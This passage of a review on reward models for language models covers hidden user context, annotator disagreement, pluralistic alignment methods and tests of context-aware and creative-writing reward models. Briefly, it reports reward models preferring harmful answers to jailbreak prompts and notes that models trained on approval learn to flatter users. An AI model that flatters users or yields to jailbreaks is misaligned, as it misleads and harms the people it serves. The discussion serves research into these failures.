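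The ranking of two responses also depends on which other responses are in the data. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), two equally common types of user judge three responses. One type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5, and it ranks above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. At 4%, the first ranks above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues stress that this would happen even with infinitely many comparisons. They also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model generally can't reproduce the choices of a mixed population.

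Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking still agrees with average utility when the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. A labeller's tiredness might nearly meet this condition, but a hidden task with opposite preferences does not, because whatever makes the invented reply better also makes the accurate one worse.

### Predicting a range of scores

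If the scorer can't see the context, it might at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that response a beats response b becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

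where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s pulls the probability towards one half. The model can therefore learn a large s for a response whose results against much better and much worse rivals are all surprisingly close to even. The share of the total variation that comes from differences between the means, called r², then measures how much of people's judgement the visible text explains.

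They tested this on HH-RLHF after removing the clue that had spoiled their first attempt. They relabelled a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so the prompt no longer showed whether a label was based on helpfulness or harmlessness. The labels came from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. For models trained on a single criterion, r² was 0.89 (helpfulness) and 0.77 (harmlessness). For the model trained on both, it fell to 0.53, so the method did detect that information was missing.

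The missing information also affected how reward models judged responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of the pairs, and one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. But the harmlessness model picked the more helpful response to innocent prompts only 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. An ordinary model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of the jailbreak pairs.

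When the two distributional models compared averages, they preferred the harmful response in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs, slightly worse than with a single score. Judging each response by the bottom end of its range instead reduced these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method penalises responses that do well under one criterion and badly under the other.

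This caution suits jailbreaks because developers know which mistake they would rather avoid, but it suits "Tell me about Kaldi" less well. A wide range of scores may indicate that the invented reply is excellent for some people and terrible for others, but you can't tell from it which of them is asking. Pitis and colleagues make this objection and propose identifying the context explicitly instead.

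### Misjudging the response and mistaking the context

Pitis and colleagues divide the error of a reward model into two parts. Let z stand for a possible context, such as reading for pleasure or writing an essay, and let p(z) be its true probability given the prompt. Let Δ(z) be the true difference in utility between two responses in that context. The difference that matters for the prompt as a whole is the average, Δ = Σ p(z) Δ(z). Now suppose the reward model works the same way with estimates q(z) for the probabilities and D(z) for the differences, so that its overall difference is D = Σ q(z) D(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) D(z) gives

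Δ − D = Σ p(z) [Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z) [p(z) − q(z)]

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first term on the right is the error from misjudging responses within each context. The second is the error from misidentifying the context, and it counts for more when the judgement depends heavily on the context.

In the Kaldi example, the true differences in favour of accuracy are −1 for the readers of the tale and 6 for the essay writers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose a scorer estimates the differences as −1 and 5, which is nearly right in both contexts, but puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Its overall difference is −0.4 where the truth is 1.1, an error of 1.5. The first term, for errors in the estimated differences, is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The second, for errors in the probabilities of who is asking,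 is 1 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2, or four fifths of the total. Here the two terms add up to exactly the total error, but in other cases mistakes partly cancel and the error is smaller than the bound.

When a prompt has one correct context and the scorer infers a single context, the second term becomes the difference between the scorer's judgement in the true context and its judgement in the inferred one. This difference can be very large when tasks have opposite preferences. In the table of histories and bedtime stories, a scorer with perfect judgement on both tasks would be off by 6 units if it misclassified the story prompt as a history, because it would report a gap of 3 in the wrong direction.

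The bound also lets us describe the Borda problem as one of overcounting: fitting to comparisons in effect overcounts people with mild preferences. Ordinary fitting favoured the invented reply by 0.05. A scorer with correct judgements of −1 and 6 would produce that figure if it used a share of about 86% for users reading for pleasure, when the true share is 70%.

Contexts can be divided coarsely or finely. With no division, the second term disappears and all the error is misjudgement. At the other extreme, a context could be as specific as "the preferred response is this one", which would make judging trivial but identifying the context as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the two errors trade off smoothly between these extremes. They suggest that for ambiguous prompts it may be better to pay people to specify the context than to rank more responses, since there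 are probably fewer contexts than possible responses.

The bound combines an identity that holds by definition with an inequality, so it can't predict which error will be larger in a real model. Pitis and colleagues assume separate estimates of the context and the preference for their analysis, but an ordinary reward model doesn't contain them. The practical value of separating the two errors depends on whether reward models use a context when they are given one, which experiments have to test.

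### Why a scorer may not learn what it could express

The proof of the Borda result treats every prompt separately and lets each response have any score. Real reward models have much less freedom. Sun and colleagues point out that a given response to a given prompt typically appears in just one comparison. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but preference datasets have about N/2. By contrast, a public contest they describe between 130 chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. With so few comparisons per response, a reward model has to generalise from similar prompts and responses.

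Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network scorer's predictions approach the true preference probabilities as the data grow, but only if the true reward is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar rewards. The rougher the reward, the more slowly their guarantee improves with data. A reward can be rough because preferences reverse between similar prompts. For example, "Tell me about Kaldi for my essay" and "Tell me about Kaldi for my daughter's bedtime" share most of their words, but the better reply differs. Whether this causes problems depends on how far apart the two prompts are in the scorer's internal representation.

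A scorer with limited capacity may also be unable to represent the interaction between prompt and response. Early extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, which Sun and colleagues trace to the 1970s, computed each score as a weighted sum of features. If some features describe only the prompt and others only the response, the prompt features are the same for both responses and cancel when the scores are subtracted. The word "story" in a prompt would then have no effect on which response the model prefers. Large language models don't have this restriction, but they can still learn a simple rule that ignores the prompt, which may be easier than learning the interaction.

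Reward models often rely on superficial features, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, that happen to predict the labels. *DynaCF* (2026) calls this shortcut learning. Length is the best-known example, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the ones labellers choose. If people often prefer the longer history and the longer story, a reward model can do fairly well on both tasks without telling them apart. Rewarding a confident tone is more dangerous, because the tone is harmless in a story about a goatherd but makes a false history more convincing.

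Removing a shortcut everywhere, such as a preference for longer responses, can cause the opposite mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some leading reward models now overcorrect and penalise long answers to mathematics problems even when they are correct. A uniform bonus or penalty for length depends only on the response, so it cannot suit both a request for a one-line definition and a request for a long bedtime story.

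Training a scorer to rely more on the prompt doesn't necessarily make it sensitive to the task. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training term that discourages shortcuts unrelated to the prompt. Response length didn't affect the resulting scorers' ratings, and they were better at detecting whether a response stayed on topic. But both replies about coffee are on topic, so detecting that isn't enough to choose between them.

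Unbalanced data make it easier for a reward model to ignore the task. Suppose 95% of the comparisons follow factual prompts and 5% follow story prompts, with the same 0.95 preference probabilities as before. A scorer that always favours accuracy will agree with the labellers 90.5% of the time, and one that recognises the task will agree 95% of the time. The gap is only 4.5 points, although the first scorer disagrees with the labellers on 95% of the story comparisons. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, it would agree with them only half the time, and training would penalise it much more.

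The choice of responses matters as well as the choice of prompts. Zhao observes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format but not subtle ones about truth. Something similar could happen with stories. Developers usually get the candidate responses from a language model, which will almost always answer a request for a bedtime story with a story rather than a factual account. Labellers then rarely compare an accurate reply with an invented one after a story prompt, so little in the data contradicts a general rule that accuracy is better, and the reward model may learn that rule from the histories and apply it to stories too.

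## How far do people disagree about the same task?

Even a reward model that recognised every task would still have to rank a funny story about a pig against a sad one, and people disagree about which is better. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems can serve people with different values, have measured this kind of disagreement and proposed ways to handle it.

### How often annotators disagree

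Many preference datasets include only one label per comparison, so they don't show whether annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

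They also report a weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between two annotators' answers, so strong preferences for opposite responses count far more than a slight preference paired with a tie. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. MultiPref scored 0.268, meaning its annotators disagreed about 73% as much as expected by chance. HelpSteer2 scored 0.389, or about 61% as much.

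To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts played a part in about a fifth of both. Aesthetic taste mattered in 14% and 22% respectively, for example when annotators compared two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors that some annotators missed or forgave accounted for similar shares. Much of this disagreement isn't about values. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer to a 356-word one on whether to give a gold or silver necklace may just be in a hurry, which is the kind of hidden context Pitis and colleagues describe.

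Reward models trained on such data score two responses almost as far apart when people disagree about which is better as when they agree. One that predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

### Who disagrees with whom

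*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey. Each then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest. The 8,011 conversations date from late 2023, so the models are long out of date, but the differences between people have probably changed less.

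The survey asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Opinions were more divided on creativity and on alignment with the participant's own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore agreed much more that a model should get its facts right than that it should share their values. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a model.

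Some of the variation came from the topic. For example, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. To hold the topic fixed, Kirk and colleagues looked for near-identical opening messages. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People still differed within such clusters.

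In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when shown with three others, while random choice would give about 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, but the 45% is weaker evidence of differing values than it seems. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a popular model could lose just because it answered one question badly.

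In more recent data, chatbot rankings differ more by voters' age than by their ethnicity or politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that in *HUMAINE*, a comparison of chatbots that records voters' backgrounds, a model's rank moved by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Ranks can exaggerate such differences, since a small change in votes moves a model several places when its rivals have similar scores.

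### The same prompts in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) controlled the prompts and the responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. They chose among a default reply from a Llama model and three responses the researchers had selected, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced.

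The two main dimensions, taken from the World Values Survey, run from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries the average preference was close to balanced, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The 21 language models that answered the same prompts varied much less. Their English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

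This uniformity affects reward models because labellers can choose only among the responses they see. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one. If the model never writes the first kind, labellers can't show that they want it. On average, a set of four responses sampled in the usual way contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised this to 60%. Researchers then trained models to express a chosen value. Those trained on the more varied data expressed it better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary samples stayed close to chance.

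The researchers picked responses to differ in values, so the survey doesn't measure how often people disagree about the responses a chatbot normally gives. It does show that preference data may lack disagreement because people had too little choice between responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have since published 233,319 comparisons collected with the method that gives more varied responses. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the responses.

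### Is there more disagreement about stories than about facts?

Readers can agree about fiction barely more often than chance would predict. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven readers compare 60 pairs of model-written pieces. Two readers made the same choice 51.9% of the time, when chance would give about 50%, and agreement corrected for chance was below 0.04. Some readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while others weighed every listed quality. Seven readers are too few to represent the public, but a reward model trained on their combined choices would have had almost no shared preference to learn.

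*CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests, dropped the story-writing questions from one test because annotators found them "very subjective to judge". It also dropped originality scores from that test when chance-corrected agreement fell below 0.4. The researchers treated correctness in mathematics as objective, so they reported no agreement figure for it. That is sensible, but it means that agreement on originality can't be compared with agreement on mathematical correctness.

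*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 annotators judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed about which response was better. The responses came from models that tend to write alike. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Someone who is offered only these two and dislikes both can't show what they would have preferred.

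*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, which was 84% for summaries of Reddit posts, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 63% for MultiPref. It makes sense that agreement was highest on summaries, because annotators can check a summary against its source. But panel sizes and instructions also differed, so the comparison between tasks is rough.

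Disagreement is therefore probably greater on creative and value-laden requests than on factual ones, but none of these studies had the same people judge both kinds using pairs of responses that were equally close in quality. Closeness strongly affects disagreement. Most people who know the evidence would pick an answer crediting the Sufis of Yemen over one crediting Kaldi, but two accurate histories of coffee might divide them as much as two good pig stories. Factual requests also produce disagreements about presentation. *Diverging Preferences* includes examples where annotators split over the layout of a comparison between two styles of hot pot, and over how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be.

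### Three forms of pluralism

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on what the system is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, the model would set out the main defensible positions instead of picking one. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. One reward model can encourage such answers by rewarding coverage of the range, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model this way. The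 method suits advice better than bedtime stories, because a child wants only one story. It can create false balance if the developer counts too many answers as reasonable.

A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. For example, if a grieving user mentions being Catholic, its reply would draw on that faith. Someone has to decide which perspectives are allowed. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

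A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of Italians would answer yes to a survey question, the model should answer yes in 60% of its runs. This is useful to someone testing a survey before sending it out, but less useful to someone who wants a consistent adviser.

Ordinary reward training is badly suited to this last aim because it magnifies small gaps between scores. If 60% of labellers prefer "yes", the starting model gives both answers equally often, and β is 0.1, the trained policy will answer "yes" about 98% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism.

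### The impossibility theorem in MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy trained on one shared reward must fall short for some groups. They assume the population divides into a fixed number of groups, and group u supplies a share η(u) of the feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the feature vector has length at most D. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training uses the usual penalty with strength β.

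With unlimited data, the fitted reward reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares. The alignment gap for a group is the penalised reward it could get from a policy trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the shared policy. The theorem states that

gap(u) ≥ ( λ / (64 β² L) ) × ε (1 − η(u)) / D²

where λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the policy. The term ε measures how distinctive the group is, and the theorem requires it to be positive. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose the spiritual reply to a loss, ε is 0.6. If the first group supplies 80% of the feedback, the factor ε(1 − η(u)) is 0.12 for it and 0.48 for the minority.

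The proof first shows that the average preference differs from the group's own, and differs more when the group is small. Choice probabilities can change only at a limited rate as the reward's weights change, so the fitted weights must also differ from the group's. A policy trained with the wrong weights then loses reward. The published sketch squares the distance between the weights, which seems to make the final factor quadratic, but small and distinctive groups would still lose most.

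The word "impossibility" overstates this result. If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can be ideal for both, whatever reward trained it. Using several reward models still leaves a gap between the policy and at least one group's ideal, but it lets developers choose which groups the gap affects. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off.

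Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on its users' choices, and repeats. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. The method then trains the policy in steps, each time improving the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 played users with one of two opposite sets of preferences. The researchers varied how many users each group had, then measured how often a single reward model predicted the groups' choices. They also measured how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge:

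| Training data (majority to minority) | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

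When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the single reward model was already no better than guessing for the minority. MaxMin improved the minority's result without apparently worsening the majority's. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be noise. Simulated users with fixed instructions are also much easier to sort into groups than real people.

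In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging where preferences are compatible, but a reply to a bereaved person cannot be both religious and secular.

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm also may not identify the worst-off group correctly. It compares scores from different groups' reward models, but pairwise choices don't determine a model's zero point, so one group could look worse off throughout training only because its model's scores are all shifted down.

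### A small set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues try to represent disagreement without identifying groups or individuals. They train a small set of weighted reward functions to be pairwise calibrated, which means that for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer one should equal the share of annotators who do. If 60% of people prefer the funny pig story, functions with 60% of the weight should score it higher.

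They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares, and prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough to keep it at or below ε, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they build the set one function at a time. The first function fits the annotators' vote shares, each later one fits what the set still gets wrong, and they then adjust the weights.

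On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions had lower error than any single function could, and the gains tapered off after about six. The comparison counts only which response a function ranks higher. If 60% of people prefer one of two stories, a single function that ranks it higher does so for everyone, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. Two functions that rank the stories in opposite orders, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. A single Bradley-Terry model could also predict the 60% correctly, but a policy trained on it could still choose the majority's story nearly every time.

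A calibrated set could in principle include a function whose judgments almost everyone rejects. The researchers prove that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the definition of an outlier is lenient when people disagree a lot. If the best available function disagrees with a random annotator 26% of the time, and the threshold is three times that rate, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees more than 78% of the time.

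Each function trains its own policy, so developers must still choose which policy answers. They can show all the answers, let the user choose, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps a story generator from writing the same story for everyone. But it would work poorly for comforting bereaved people, because an atheist could still get a religious reply 60% of the time even if the set is calibrated.

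### Values that are not up for aggregation

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that a model should not represent every preference. They want competence to be the objective, subject to requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Within those limits, they would allow pluralism in matters such as language, local conventions and trade-offs between individual and collective interests. Under this rule, labellers who preferred the Kaldi story told as history would be wrong even if they were the majority.

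Kazeev and Phan's argument is strongest on facts. When asked in general, people say they want accurate answers, but they often reward answers that agree with what they already believe, so a model trained on approval can learn to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan also point to widespread views that developers wouldn't want a model to promote, citing UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly. A model that faithfully represents local majorities would endorse physical punishment in some places. Sorensen and colleagues already allow safety restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer, so the disagreement is partly about whether to set such limits first or add them later.

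Critics could reply that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing it is "tradition-bound", but argue that each part can be tested by something other than popularity, such as whether a claim is true or a plan works. That defence holds for coffee but is less convincing for punishment. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could describe the practice accurately and honestly. To rule the practice out, they need competence to include the child's welfare, yet they also say that choosing among contested outcomes is a legitimate value trade-off. The accuracy constraint also varies by task, since it can't apply to the pig's rocket as it does to the history of coffee.

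### When the prompt doesn't say whose values count

"I'm struggling with a loss" is almost certainly a request for comfort, but it doesn't show whether the writer would welcome a prayer. Suppose a spiritual reply is 3 units better than a secular one for half the people who send this message, and 3 units worse for the other half. A scorer with perfect information about both groups' preferences, but only the message to go on, will correctly predict an average difference of zero and be wrong by 3 units for every individual. Better recognition of the task can't reduce that error, because the scorer has already identified the task correctly.

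The model may be able to learn the user's values from earlier messages or by asking, but that doesn't settle whose values should count. When a parent asks how to discipline a child, the child also has an interest in the answer, and the company that runs the model may have its own rules. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats such conflicts as a separate source of misalignment, because a system with a well-specified objective and transparent behaviour can still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage these conflicts, including by giving affected people a way to contest decisions.

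Fitting one reward to conflicting judgements also settles the conflict, by a rule close to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that the training objective hides this choice. Annotators can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for a story, but they can't work out from the parent's question how much weight to give the child, even by reading carefully.

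## Do trained reward models change their judgement when the task changes?

A reward model can in principle score the Yemen reply higher after a request for a history of coffee and the Kaldi reply higher after a request for a bedtime story. Researchers test whether trained models do this by keeping the responses fixed, changing the context and checking whether the ranking changes. Published tests suggest that context has some effect on the scores, but that the same response often still ranks higher when the order should reverse.

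### Pairs that reverse with the context

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues released a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the better response in one context is the worse one in the other. One prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamins and the invention of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers restaurant sales and supply chains. The first would suit a student who needs the essay for a nutrition class, and the second would suit a student entering a business studies competition.

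Each context is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion is a single sentence about what to reward, such as "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry". A scenario describes the user's situation in at most 100 words without stating the criterion, so the scorer has to infer it.

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the criteria, scenarios and responses, then rejected items that broke a list of requirements. This left 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 items of each form without seeing the labels. Their judgements matched 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

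A scorer that ignores the context picks the same response both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Its expected accuracy is 50%, and every model came close to that when the researchers withheld the context:

| Scorer | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (ordinary reward model, 13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (ordinary reward model) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
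| GPT-4 Turbo (as judge) | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B (as judge) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

When given a scenario, RM-Mistral-7B was 75% accurate, the same as a scorer that correctly reverses its choice on only half the items and ignores the context on the rest. Suppose a scorer reverses its choice correctly on a share q of the items and keeps the same choice on the others. It gets both contexts right on the items where it reverses and one of two right on the others, so its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, which is 75% when q is 0.5.

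The ordinary reward models scored about 10 points higher with a criterion than with a scenario. Users rarely supply a criterion. If they give any context, it is more likely to be a scenario like the nutrition class, so the scenario results are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

Pitis and colleagues also told the scorers that the user was looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings, an instruction that should reverse nearly every judgement. They tested this on 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. UltraRM's agreement with the voters fell from 77.1% to 71.9%, whereas reversing every judgement would have cut it to about 23%. Agreement fell from 77.6% to 64.8% for RM-Mistral-7B and from 72.0% to 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

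This is a hard test for a reward model, because ordinary preference data contain few, if any, comparisons in which a response is preferred because it is bad. A teacher might reasonably want a weak essay for pupils to correct, and a reward model that can't favour weak essays would train the policy to write a good one instead.

### What training on reversals changes

The last row of the table comes from what Pitis and colleagues call a context-aware reward model. They trained RM-Mistral-7B further on about 34,000 comparisons. About 20,000 of these came from RPR, and the rest were ordinary comparisons with a generic context such as "Overall quality". Accuracy on scenarios rose from 74.9% to 96.2%. The same training raised the accuracy of a smaller model, with two billion parameters, from 65.5% to 90.9%.

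GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training items and the test items, so part of this gain could come from learning patterns in that model's writing. A side experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers trained another copy of RM-Mistral-7B on two other collections with explicit contexts, plus some ordinary comparisons, but no RPR data, and its accuracy on RPR scenarios still rose to 86.1%. The model trained on RPR also improved on Multifaceted Bench, which is built from another team's data, from 67.9% to 78.7%. Ordinary reward models therefore seem to ignore context largely because their training data seldom require them to use it.

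Better use of context helps only if the reward model is given the right context. The Chatbot Arena comparisons did not include any, so GPT-4 inferred a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses. The context-aware model matched the voters' choices 78.1% of the time with these inferred criteria, barely more than the 77.2% without them. When GPT-4 had access to the voter's choice before writing the criterion, agreement rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated because the criterion could reveal the choice, but the gap suggests that the main difficulty on real prompts is identifying the context, the second of the two sources of error in Pitis and colleagues' bound.

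### Writing with no errors to find

Changing the task can also change what makes one response better than another. On many tests of reward models, the worse response has an identifiable fault, such as a false statement or unsafe advice. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on creative writing where the worse response has no such fault. They first released their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

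The dataset has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres that include fiction, poetry, humour and advertising. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

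The preferred responses were rated clearly higher than the rejected ones, averaging 2.9 against 1.6 in English. However, the responses were only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred ones averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a scorer that always chose the longer text might have done better than chance.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (scalar) | 46.8% | 53.5% |
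| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The eight scalar results average 52.7%. About 95% of the time, a scorer that guessed on 1,200 pairs would get between about 47% and 53% right, so the 62.6% for RM-Mistral-7B is modestly above chance. Ying and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they describe the results as statistically indistinguishable from chance. AceMath-7B-RM was designed for mathematics, so its poor result on stories and poems is unsurprising.

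The results also probably contain an error. The English scores for AceMath-7B-RM and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model have the same average and standard deviation, and they match in seven of the eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Two such different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so somebody may have copied one row over the other. Leaving out either row raises the scalar average only to 53.5%, so the main finding doesn't depend on which row is wrong.

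Ying and colleagues emphasize how much a reward model's accuracy varies between genres. AceMath-7B-RM got 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs right and 61.5% of the Chinese role-play pairs. But the four scalar models' scores on Chinese poetry (18.2%, 54.5%, 63.6% and 81.8%) are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. If so, AceMath-7B-RM got two of them right, and chance on a few pairs could explain most of the difference. Scalar models' scores on English fiction ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. That spread is harder to attribute to chance, because fiction covers 15 of the dataset's 51 categories of writing.

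The paper's abstract compares the scalar average with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, but 81.8% is one model's English score. The six generative results average about 65%, and the lowest, 50.3%, is no better than guessing. Generative models still score higher on average, but reasoning alone can't explain the best result. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before it judges and has the same number of parameters as the top model, yet its English score is 25 points lower. The 14 general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage.

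Newer judges have done only slightly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, retested a sample of 263 pairs in June 2026 with models including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Average accuracy was 57.7%. Giving the judges written criteria raised it to 57.8%, although similar criteria had improved judgements of some research reports by about 16 points.

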